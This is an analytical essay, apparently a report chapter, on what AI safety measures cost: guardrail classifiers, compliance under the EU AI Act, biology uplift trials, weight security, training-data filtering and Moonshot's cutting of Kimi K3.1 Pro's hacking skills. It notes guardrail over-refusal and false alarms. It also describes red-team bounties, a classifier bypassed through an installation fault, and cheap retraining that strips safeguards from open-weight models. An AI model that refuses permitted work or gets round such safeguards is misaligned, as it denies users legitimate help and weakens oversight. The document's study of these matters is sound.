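Training the smaller second model, SafePred-8B, took 36 chip-hours, or less than $150 at $4 per chip-hour, but the agent was only 9% faster with it than with the large version. The number of checks may affect the delay more than the size of the model that makes them.

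False alarms also accumulate over a long task. In a separate test, SafePred wrongly labelled 4.5% of safe actions as risky. If these errors were independent, a task with 20 safe actions would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. The agent would have to make another attempt after each one, so part of the effect of over-refusal by this kind of guardrail is a larger bill and a longer wait.

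### What a small host can copy

A small host can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard for free instead of building its own classifier. The licence allows anyone to change it and use it commercially. The host writes its policy in ordinary language, and the classifier reasons about whether a text breaks it, so the host needs no labelled examples to start. Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists the smaller version as using 3.6 billion parameters per token, close to the classifier in the size example. It needs more computing per request than the example suggests, because it also writes out its reasoning.

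OpenAI warns that reasoning models can be slow and expensive to run on all content, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. To limit the expense, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model checks. A small host can do the same, and so can a company that rents its model over the internet, since the classifier needs only the text.

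Probes are harder to copy. They need access to the model's internal numbers, which a company renting a model does not have, and a host that switches to another model has to train a new probe. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for adding theirs to SGLang and vLLM, two programs that many hosts use to serve models, so installing the software is easier than getting the training data. They trained the probe on 52,387 conversations, and it was still improving when they reached about a million labelled passages. More than half of the conversations came from real use, and a new host has no such record of its own customers.

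A small host could use public data to choose a rough threshold for its filter. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. On production traffic, the two systems then refused 0.073% and 0.038%. A small host would struggle to check its own threshold this way. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, it would need 200,000 requests to collect 100 refusals, which would take more than six months at 1,000 requests a day. Someone would then have to read each refusal to decide whether it was wrong.

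A large lab can also pay people to attack its filters. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the first Constitutional Classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours and received $95,000, mostly in bounties. That sum excludes the staff who ran the programme and judged the results. Testers spent another 1,736 hours attacking the successor. One apparent success against the first system came from a fault in the installation, which kept sending a little text after the classifier had flagged it. A host that downloads a well-tested classifier therefore still has to test its own installation.

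Reducing false alarms also takes expert work. Before Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, its staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from inside and outside the company, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. A small company could do this for the few topics its customers ask about, especially if those customers are experts. A nursing school, for example, could have its teachers review the questions its chatbot wrongly refused.

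## Fixed costs of testing, security and legal paperwork

The costs of testing, security and documentation are mostly fixed, unlike the computing bill for a filter, so they take up a larger share of small developers' budgets. The difference is hard to estimate because developers publish few of their costs, and many public estimates come from people arguing for or against a law.

### The bill for a draft of the EU AI Act

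In late 2023, the EU's institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to test it, involve independent experts, document it and run a quality management system (written procedures for checking the company's own work). The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what this would cost for models of different sizes, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train the model.

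| | Model of 10²⁴ FLOP | Model of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total bill | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Bill as a share of investment plus bill | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The internal evaluation takes five extra employees three months, at San Francisco salaries. Three are operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on €424,906 who try to make the model misbehave. The Future Society assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute lengthens this work by a third, so evaluating the larger model takes 5.3 months.

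The Future Society estimates that an external evaluation costs about €92,000. This covers outside experts at $3,000 a day for ten days, a month of help from the developer's own staff, and a flat €30,000 for everything else. The Future Society assumes that one model in ten fails and needs a second evaluation, which raises the expected cost by 10%, to €101,162. For the largest model, it assumes a three-month evaluation and a 90% chance of failing the first time. Documentation and quality management cost €360,000 for each model, nearly all of it for the quality management system.

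The compliance bill is about 1.7 times as high for the larger model as for the smaller one, while the investment is about 33 times as high. If a project with a budget of €5 million had to pay the smaller bill, compliance would make up about 14% of its total cost. This is a rough upper figure, because €5 million would not buy the hardware for a model of 10²⁴ FLOP at The Future Society's prices, and a smaller model might need less testing. European salaries are also often half of San Francisco salaries or less. Halving the salaries would reduce the bill to about €624,000, or 11% of the total.

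The Future Society describes its assumptions as conservative, meaning that they raise the estimated cost, but some of its other assumptions lower that cost as a share of investment. It gives every developer the same payroll of €41.4 million, which is half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022 and two-thirds of the investment in the smaller model. If a lean team spent only €5 million on staff and its hardware and energy spending stayed the same as in the estimate, the share would be about 3.3% instead of 1.34%. The investment also includes the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can use them again for its next model. The Future Society includes the full price because it considers raising the money for the chips the real obstacle at this scale.

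The estimate also covers only the costs that Article 28b would have added. It excludes the costs of attacking models to find faults and training them to avoid harmful speech, on the assumption that the companies already do both. A newcomer that does neither would face those costs as well.

The Future Society called the costs negligible and recommended stricter binding rules for models of 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU did not adopt Article 28b in that form. According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter of the code of practice that accompanies the final Act concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. A €5 million project would therefore normally avoid the cost of complying with that chapter.

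### Other estimates of the paperwork

In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, estimated that a large company would need at most one more programme manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer to meet the draft's rules for the most advanced models. At The Future Society's salaries, those three people would cost about €825,000 a year. The table's figure of €823,662 is close only by coincidence, because it is for one model rather than one year, but the two estimates are at least of the same order. Brundage's estimate assumes that the company already does serious safety work.

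Brundage made one exception, recommending that the draft drop its target for the engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities. The target was 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest project outside safety. A frontier lab may have hundreds of people working on its next model, so he thought companies would have to nearly double their engineering staff or drastically cut their other work. Unlike the cost of the paperwork, this cost would have grown with the company.

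*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats higher estimates for the AI Act, of up to €400,000 for bringing a system into compliance and up to 17% of development costs. The two figures come from different sources and may not describe the same project. According to the paper, such costs give companies a reason to avoid as many of the Act's requirements as possible, while fines of up to 7% of global revenue give them a reason to comply with the letter of the law. A company might therefore redesign a product to fall outside one of the Act's categories without making it any safer.

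In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart (2025) estimated how many hours a frontier lab would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025, while legislators were still debating it. Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He used leading language models to produce the estimates from the text of the bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

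At $100.61 an hour, a rate for lawyers in one of California's official estimates, those hours would cost between about $108,000 and $283,000 in the first year. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, so even the upper figure is less than 0.3% of the training cost. It is also well below The Future Society's total. The estimate in hours leaves out the fees of the outside auditors that the bill required.

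Rinehart's estimates are high mainly compared with official ones. In an earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three language models to play a compliance officer and estimate how many hours complying with each of three rules would take in the first year. Two are Californian privacy rules, on risk assessments and automated decisions. The third is a proposed federal rule that would require developers of the largest models to report to the government every quarter.

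| Rule | Official hours per company | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting | 333 | 280 | 380–1,140 |

Rinehart's conclusion that the language models consistently predicted much higher costs than the officials did holds in the first year for Claude and, less clearly, for Grok, but not for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure for federal reporting is lower than the official one, and its ranges for the other two rules include or fall partly below the official numbers. For later years, all three models predicted higher costs than California's officials did.

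Language models playing compliance officers have no timesheets on which to base their estimates. Claude's estimate for one rule was 1,140 hours and ChatGPT's was 280, so at least one is badly wrong, and averaging the two would not help much. Rinehart calls the estimates heroic and treats them as a gut check. Rinehart (2025) used the method again for a Californian bill on automated decisions and reported a cost of between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years.

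Rinehart's criticism of official estimates is stronger than the alternative he offers. The federal figure of 333 hours per company comes from dividing a guess of 5,000 hours by 15 companies, although the agency expected between zero and 15. Dividing by five companies would give 1,000 hours each. Rinehart also cites a government audit that found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

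He also points out that a small business often has no employee who can do a risk assessment. California assumed that employees would do the work and estimated its cost at $6,768, based on 120 hours at $56.40 an hour. Hiring a consultant at $148 an hour would raise the cost to $17,760. The small business would then pay 2.6 times as much as a large company that uses its own employees, even before the costs are compared with revenue.

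### What happened under privacy law

Measurements of a law's effects on companies would be better evidence than forecasts. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the obvious one to study because it applies to small and large companies alike. A working paper by Janßen and colleagues, cited in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave, and that the benefit consumers got from apps fell by about a third.

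This is evidence that a law can drive products off the market, but the number of apps does not show how large their developers were. Small developers probably made many of them, but a large company can also drop an app that few people use. Consumers lost a third of their benefit, which suggests that at least some of the missing apps had value.

Not all compliance costs are fixed. According to figures cited by O'Keefe and Frazier, the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation, while HSBC once estimated that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year on complying with rules against financial crime, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its American business. A bank with more customers has more transactions to check. Similarly, an AI company required to investigate every suspicious conversation would have costs that rise with use, while a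 company that only had to file a report on each model would not.

### The price of testing for dangerous abilities

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work, which a quiz of a model's knowledge about viruses can't show. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience could use a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught them the methods. Their tasks, which included growing human cells and assembling DNA, stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

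Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and took part in the work, the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. The money came from Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies. A $1.9 million trial would be 38% of the budget of a $5 million project and about 0.1% of the budget of a $2 billion one.

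Even at that price, the result is imprecise. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis of all the tasks combined suggests AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with plausible values from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer that wanted to rule out a doubling would have had to pay for a larger or longer trial.

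Time is short even for rich developers, since companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of a model's training to its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests, which companies can repeat for every model, are still a good guide. At the same price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, or $760,000 each if five labs split the cost equally.

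METR thinks a shortage of people who can run trials is a bigger barrier than money. It points out that written tests are also expensive to create, with estimates of $0.4 million for a well-known virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broader biology test. But once a written test exists, other developers can run it on their own models at little cost. METR also argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed, because the organisers can easily let participants use one more model. However, this would not give the new model's developer a separate result, because participants in the AI group could switch freely between models and the trial measured the models' combined effect. A developer that wanted a result for its own model would need a separate group of perhaps 75 people.

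For most small developers, it makes sense to rely on the results of other people's trials instead of running their own. If the best models of mid-2025 gave beginners little help with biological work, a weaker general-purpose model probably gives them less. This reasoning fails for a model with special training in biology, and it depends on someone else having paid for a trial. Governments sometimes pay. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a study that Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, supported from its research funds, with OpenAI providing access to its models.

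Outside audits are another large expense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that the most basic of its four levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the second at least $1 million. The top two levels, in which auditors have continuous access to the company, could cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends the basic level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

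These prices are several times The Future Society's figure of €101,162 for an external evaluation, partly because the auditors would examine both a model and the company's safety and security practices. If a €5 million project had to buy a $600,000 audit instead of that evaluation, its compliance costs would rise from about 14% to 20% of the total. The developer of the 10²⁶ FLOP model would still pay less than 0.1%.

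### The price of guarding the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. A 2024 report from RAND, an American research organisation, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels that are widely used to judge a developer's protection. The levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped states. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped write the report.

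The scale ranks defences by the attackers they can stop, without giving their costs, but the description of the highest level gives an idea of the expense. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes Security Level 5 as keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection, which employees can reach only from inside a room built for handling secret information. The company also vets every piece of hardware that touches the weights and regularly hires skilled attackers to try to steal them.

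Much of the cost is indirect, because researchers who have to enter a sealed room to work with a model will work more slowly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore recommends standards that protect productivity and that developers can update. Some improvements could come fairly quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Companies also lack the secret intelligence that governments have about attackers, and they can't buy it.

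Companies say little about what they spend. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources its security standard requires. The standard is meant to stop most attackers, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but not state hackers who develop new methods for a particular target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard for later models. Bengio and colleagues note that some other developers have made no public commitment on security.

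Suppose, for illustration, that a serious defence takes ten specialists who each cost $300,000 a year. The total of $3 million is 0.15% of a $2 billion budget but 60% of a $5 million one. A small developer that rents computers from a large cloud company gets part of this defence, such as guarded buildings, with the rent, but it still has to control which of its own people and programs can copy the weights.

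A smaller developer may not need security as strong as a frontier lab's. Brundage suggests that developers prepare for attackers whose budgets are in proportion to what the model cost, since few thieves would spend $50 million to steal something they could build for $5 million. By this rule, a developer of billion-dollar models should plan for Security Level 5, and a cheaper model needs less. Security would then be less like a fixed cost and more like one that grows with the cost of the model. The rule works less well when a cheap model has a rare and dangerous ability, because its development cost is then a poor guide to the damage a thief could do.

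Brundage also thinks companies should share the cost of some work, including research into the second-highest security level and rewards for outsiders who report faults. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. Shared research would help smaller developers most if the results were public, but each company would still have to install and run the defences.

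### Letting AI do the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will make compliance much cheaper. Future AI agents could test models, write the required reports, watch for security incidents, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. The two lawyers say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would ease the trade-off between regulating too early and too late. It would also weaken the objection that rules favour large firms.

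If AI reduced the cost of internal evaluation, documentation and quality management by 80% and left external evaluation unchanged, the bill for the smaller model would fall from €823,662 to about €246,000, based on The Future Society's figures. For the €5 million project, the share of the total would fall from 14% to just under 5%. The largest developer's share would fall from 0.07% to 0.03%. The small project would still spend a far larger share than the largest developer, but it could more easily survive the expense.

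Paul Ohm, a law professor, expects the burden of most regulations to fall almost to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier, who discuss his essay, think more of it will remain. Software cannot guard a data centre's doors. Some tests need people by design, such as those in which human experts try to trick a model. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights, an AI agent cannot shorten the wait. The biology trial had all three kinds of requirement, since it needed a laboratory, human beginners and eight weeks.

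Some tools are already marketed as cheap help with the AI Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined twelve of them, most of which ask a company about its AI system and list the duties that apply. They found the tools useful only for early orientation. The tools covered duties on data, robustness and cybersecurity less well than the system's risk category, and their advice often repeated the law without specifying who should do what. A small company that relied on such a report could wrongly believe it had complied and leave out a safeguard as a result.

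That is a reason to distrust these tools, but it is weak evidence against O'Keefe and Frazier, because only two of the twelve used AI in their checks. Most of the others were questionnaires with fixed rules, and Tao and colleagues collected all 48 of their reports from questionnaires.

Timing is a harder problem, because a law may take effect before there are tools that make compliance cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until an automated tool can do the compliance work at an acceptable price. Their example law would restrict the export of weights for models that cost more than $10 million in computing and make a person without advanced training 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen. It would take effect only once a tool could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of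 no more than 1% each.

A company with a $10 million model could easily afford a $10,000 test, but not a $1.9 million trial. However, someone must first show that the cheaper test is accurate. Even if it made no mistakes, it would have to identify about 300 dangerous models correctly before a regulator could be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of them. Nobody has 300 such models, and confirming that each one is dangerous with a trial like that of Hong and colleagues would cost about $570 million. A regulator could accept weaker evidence, and the example leaves that to the official's "reasonable discretion". If the official insisted on the stated accuracy, the law might never take effect. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the general risk that a dangerous ability may arrive before a tool that can detect it cheaply.

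## What safety measures cost the makers of open-weight models

Protecting a model's weights is a large fixed cost for a small developer, and one that publishes its weights avoids most of it. Such a developer also doesn't pay for the computing that classifiers use when other people run the model on their own machines. But Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models, still needs safeguards for the service through which it sells access to them over the internet. It also has to protect the weights until it publishes them, and keep protecting any more dangerous version it has decided not to release.

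A developer that releases a model's weights can't correct mistakes in the copies users have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A closed lab can also launch with a strict filter and loosen it later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter. An open-weight developer has to get the protection right before release and build it into the weights, because users can switch off any safeguard outside the weights.

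The developer may also have less reason to pay for that protection. Several companies may modify and republish an open-weight model before it reaches a user, and Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to establish who is accountable for harm. In Tsoy's model, a firm that paid only a tenth of its accident costs bought no safety data of its own.

### Filtering the training data

If developers keep dangerous material out of the training data, they don't need to make the model unlearn it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. Their filter first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of documents were not flagged and stayed in the data. A small classifier could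 then select which of the flagged documents to remove.

The classifier that filtered the training text used an estimated 0.83% as much compute as training the model. This share shrinks for larger models, because the classifier's compute depends on the amount of text rather than the size of the model. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, would need about ten times the training compute, and the classifier would add less than 0.1%.

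Filtering looks more expensive when measured in chip-hours. The run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. *Alignment Pretraining* needed about 20,000 chip-hours to train a model of the same size, so filtering would add roughly 14% to that total. The keyword search ran on ordinary processors, so the H100s were probably idle for part of the run. A developer could avoid some of this idle time, and it can reuse the filtered text for its next model.

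The filter also reduces the amount of training data. Its strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the keyword search, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final phase. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced that loss to 5.0%, so nearly half of the documents flagged there were acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the missing text by repeating some of the remaining text, and found no loss in abilities unrelated to the filtered topic. A company that sells its model to biologists would still want to test biology separately, because the researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

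The filtered models resisted the researchers' attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training (a step is one adjustment of the weights) on 300 million tokens of text. They resisted more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added protection after the main training.

However, a filtered model can use dangerous information supplied to it, such as a scientific paper, which matters if the model is connected to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues combined the filter with a defence that disrupts how a model processes harmful requests, and this helped when documents were supplied. None of their defences held when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied documents.

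The models in this experiment were also weak. The researchers measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics close to biological weapons, and stopped training once a model could answer about 50% correctly, compared with 25% by guessing. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the harmless text that remains. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

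Filtering has also failed in practice. According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found that a version of it did not work for gpt-oss. The reason is hard to know because developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. The review suggests that filtering works best for a whole field of science and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as using toxic language.

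A developer may discover such a failure only after a long training run, and fixing it means filtering the data again and retraining from scratch. A developer could accept retraining at $80,000 a run. But The Future Society put the investment in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at almost €2 billion, and at that price a developer would be strongly tempted to release the model anyway. Small trial runs could reveal some faults earlier, but they might miss abilities that appear only in the full-size model.

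### Training that resists later change

Other methods try to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. They don't require the developer to do a new training run, but they have a poor record. Their inventors often report that a model withstands training on thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens.

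The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left one of them, TAR, out of their comparison because it takes a lot of computing, is delicate to run, and had harmed unrelated abilities in earlier tests.

This is a poor trade-off for most developers, because every honest customer gets a worse model while an attacker faces only a small extra expense. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although it is unclear how hard it would be to obtain suitable training data. The same doubt applies to filtered models, despite their better results. A $50 expense might deter a curious teenager, but Tse and colleagues warned that one skilled team can retrain the model and republish it for everyone else.

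### Testing a deliberately worsened version

Someone will probably try to make a published model more dangerous, so its developer can test how dangerous it can be made before releasing it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. In July 2025, the company delayed the release for additional safety testing and trained a version to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published it.

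The retraining test does not remove any of the model's abilities. It takes time, computing power and, above all, experts. Casper and colleagues say that trying every way to retrain a model would take far too much computing, so the testers have to know which methods are likely to work. A halfhearted test is cheaper and makes the model look safer. The test also leaves the developer with a dangerous copy of the model that it has to guard or delete.

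A developer may pay for such a test while its rivals skip it. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harmful uses. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but customers and regulators cannot give credit for tests they don't know about.

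Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's standard for release a moving target because it compares each model with those already available. Suppose the best available model completes 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and developers treat an increase of five percentage points as insubstantial. Ten successive releases, each adding five points, would raise the figure to 70% without any developer breaking the rule.

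FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has made some of this testing cheaper by publishing free software for it. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They measured biochemical and hacking abilities in open-weight Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with model size.

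A likely reason is that a small model has little dangerous ability for its safeguards to hide. As a hypothetical example, a small model might complete 2% of dangerous tasks with safeguards and 5% without them, while a large model might complete 5% with safeguards and 60% without them. If their developers tested them only with safeguards, the two models would look almost equally safe.

The result suggests that testing without safeguards is most valuable for large models, whose developers can best afford it. But size is only a rough guide, because Dombrowski and colleagues studied two model families that are now old, and newer models can do more with the same number of parameters. A rule that exempted every model below a certain size from this testing would need regular revision.

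### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own servers for a while before it publishes the weights. During that time, it can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards or cancel the publication. The model loses no capability and the developer can charge for access, so the main drawback is that people who want the weights have to wait. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, at most twelve days later.

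A short wait before releasing the weights catches only frequent problems. If a type of misuse came to light about once a month on average, a developer would have only a 33% chance of seeing it within twelve days. Criminals who know that the weights are coming can also wait for them, so the developer may see less misuse on its own servers than will occur after the release.

More elaborate arrangements let developers keep some control for longer, but with greater drawbacks. A developer could publish part of the model and keep the rest on its own server, but the two parts would have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small. A developer could instead make the model run only on special secure hardware, which many smaller developers could not afford. A third option is encryption that lets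 a computer work on data without decrypting it. Casper and colleagues say existing tools for this can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, which makes them too limited for a model with trillions. All three are at best intermediate steps, because the developer loses this control when it publishes the full weights.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by training an existing model, Kimi K3, much further. As the training continued, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security-related text in the general data for a middle phase of training, and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both phases and kept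 the general programming tasks.

Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. In an internal test, it compared the model with a version trained without these cuts. Both had to write working attacks on recently disclosed weaknesses in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The table gives the results, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

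| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But without them, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the gain.

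An attacker could make up some of the difference by trying more often. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts. If the released model was also given three attempts, all tasks were equally hard and every attempt was independent, the version without the cuts would succeed on about 54% of single attempts and the released model on about 43%. The released model would then need between four and five attempts to reach 90.5%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may be unable to solve some however often it tries, so the cuts could protect some software much better than this calculation suggests.

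Other models reduce the benefit further. Anyone who wanted a downloadable model for hacking could already choose DeepSeek's, which scored higher on this test than the released Kimi. If DeepSeek's was the best alternative, a Kimi without cuts would have raised the highest score among downloadable models by 4.8 points, from 85.7% to 90.5%. By this measure, the benefit to the public was about half the 9.5-point drop in Kimi's score.

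*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would push the absolute limit of hacking ability further, rather than to make K3.1 Pro harmless. The company said the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

Government tests broadly support that claim. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a December report by the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the two models on three simulated computer networks. Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June, roughly five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. However, Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach this level, and Anthropic can still monitor Mythos 5's users.

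K3, the predecessor, was not harmless even though it solved only 33.3% of Moonshot's tasks. British and American officials tested it for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, they concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it and given it initial network access. The released K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's tasks as K3.

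What Moonshot gave up is harder to determine because neither Maier nor Baptista reports a programming score for the version without the cuts. The released model was still competitive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. But if the version without the cuts had scored 68%, for example, Moonshot would have given up first place on this test.

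The model is probably also less useful for defending software, since finding a weakness is the first step in both attacking and repairing a program. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations check old software that nobody else examines. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate such closely related skills. A company that offers its model online could keep a less restricted version for security firms it has vetted, but it would have to guard that version's weights.

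The timing of the cuts probably kept the direct cost down, because Moonshot was going to train K3 further anyway and could leave out some material without repeating the earlier, more expensive training. Cutting material this late may also give shallower protection than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models were not trained on the excluded material at any stage. K3.1 Pro retained what K3 had already learned and was still excellent at programming. The 81% applies to the model as Moonshot released it, and someone who trained it on security tasks again might recover much of the difference.

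Moonshot may also have had legal reasons. A week before the announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools for discovering weaknesses. Moonshot must have started the training well before the draft appeared, but it may have expected such rules.

Maier proposes that other developers publish the same comparison. Each would have to train a second version of its model, at least for the later phases. Customers could then see what they lose because of a filter, and outsiders could judge whether the filter is worth having.

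### What openness gives in return

A developer could avoid all these problems by keeping its weights private, but its users would then lose the benefits of an open model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that open-weight models are often cheaper and that companies and researchers like being able to train them for particular tasks. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. Özcan and colleagues add that open weights give startups, teachers and governments tools they could not otherwise get.

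Open weights also help safety research. Casper and colleagues mention that outside researchers could study a model close to the frontier because DeepSeek published R1. Most of the experiments on safety training described earlier also used open-weight models, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can read the results for free. A developer that counts only its own expenses leaves out both this benefit and the harm its model does to strangers.

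Some benefits of open weights come from the same property as the risks. A hospital can keep its records private because the developer cannot see how anyone uses the model, but for the same reason the developer cannot see criminal use. Outsiders can find faults that the developer missed, but by then the developer can no longer repair every copy.

The effect on competition is harder to weigh. A free AI model limits what closed labs can charge, which benefits customers. But in most of the models of AI races, an extra competitor makes everyone less careful. The same release could therefore count as a benefit or a harm, depending on whether the new model competes for ordinary customers or helps its maker catch up with the leaders.

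Advocates often argue that one more open-weight model adds little danger because similar models are already available, and the DeepSeek score in Moonshot's test gives this some support. But in that case, the new model also adds less access, privacy and competition than the first one did. Releasing it can still be worthwhile if it is better at legitimate work, cheaper to run or safer than the model people would otherwise download. Hedlin applies the safety argument to countries, warning that if the United States abandoned open weights, the rest of the world would use Chinese models that may be more dangerous.

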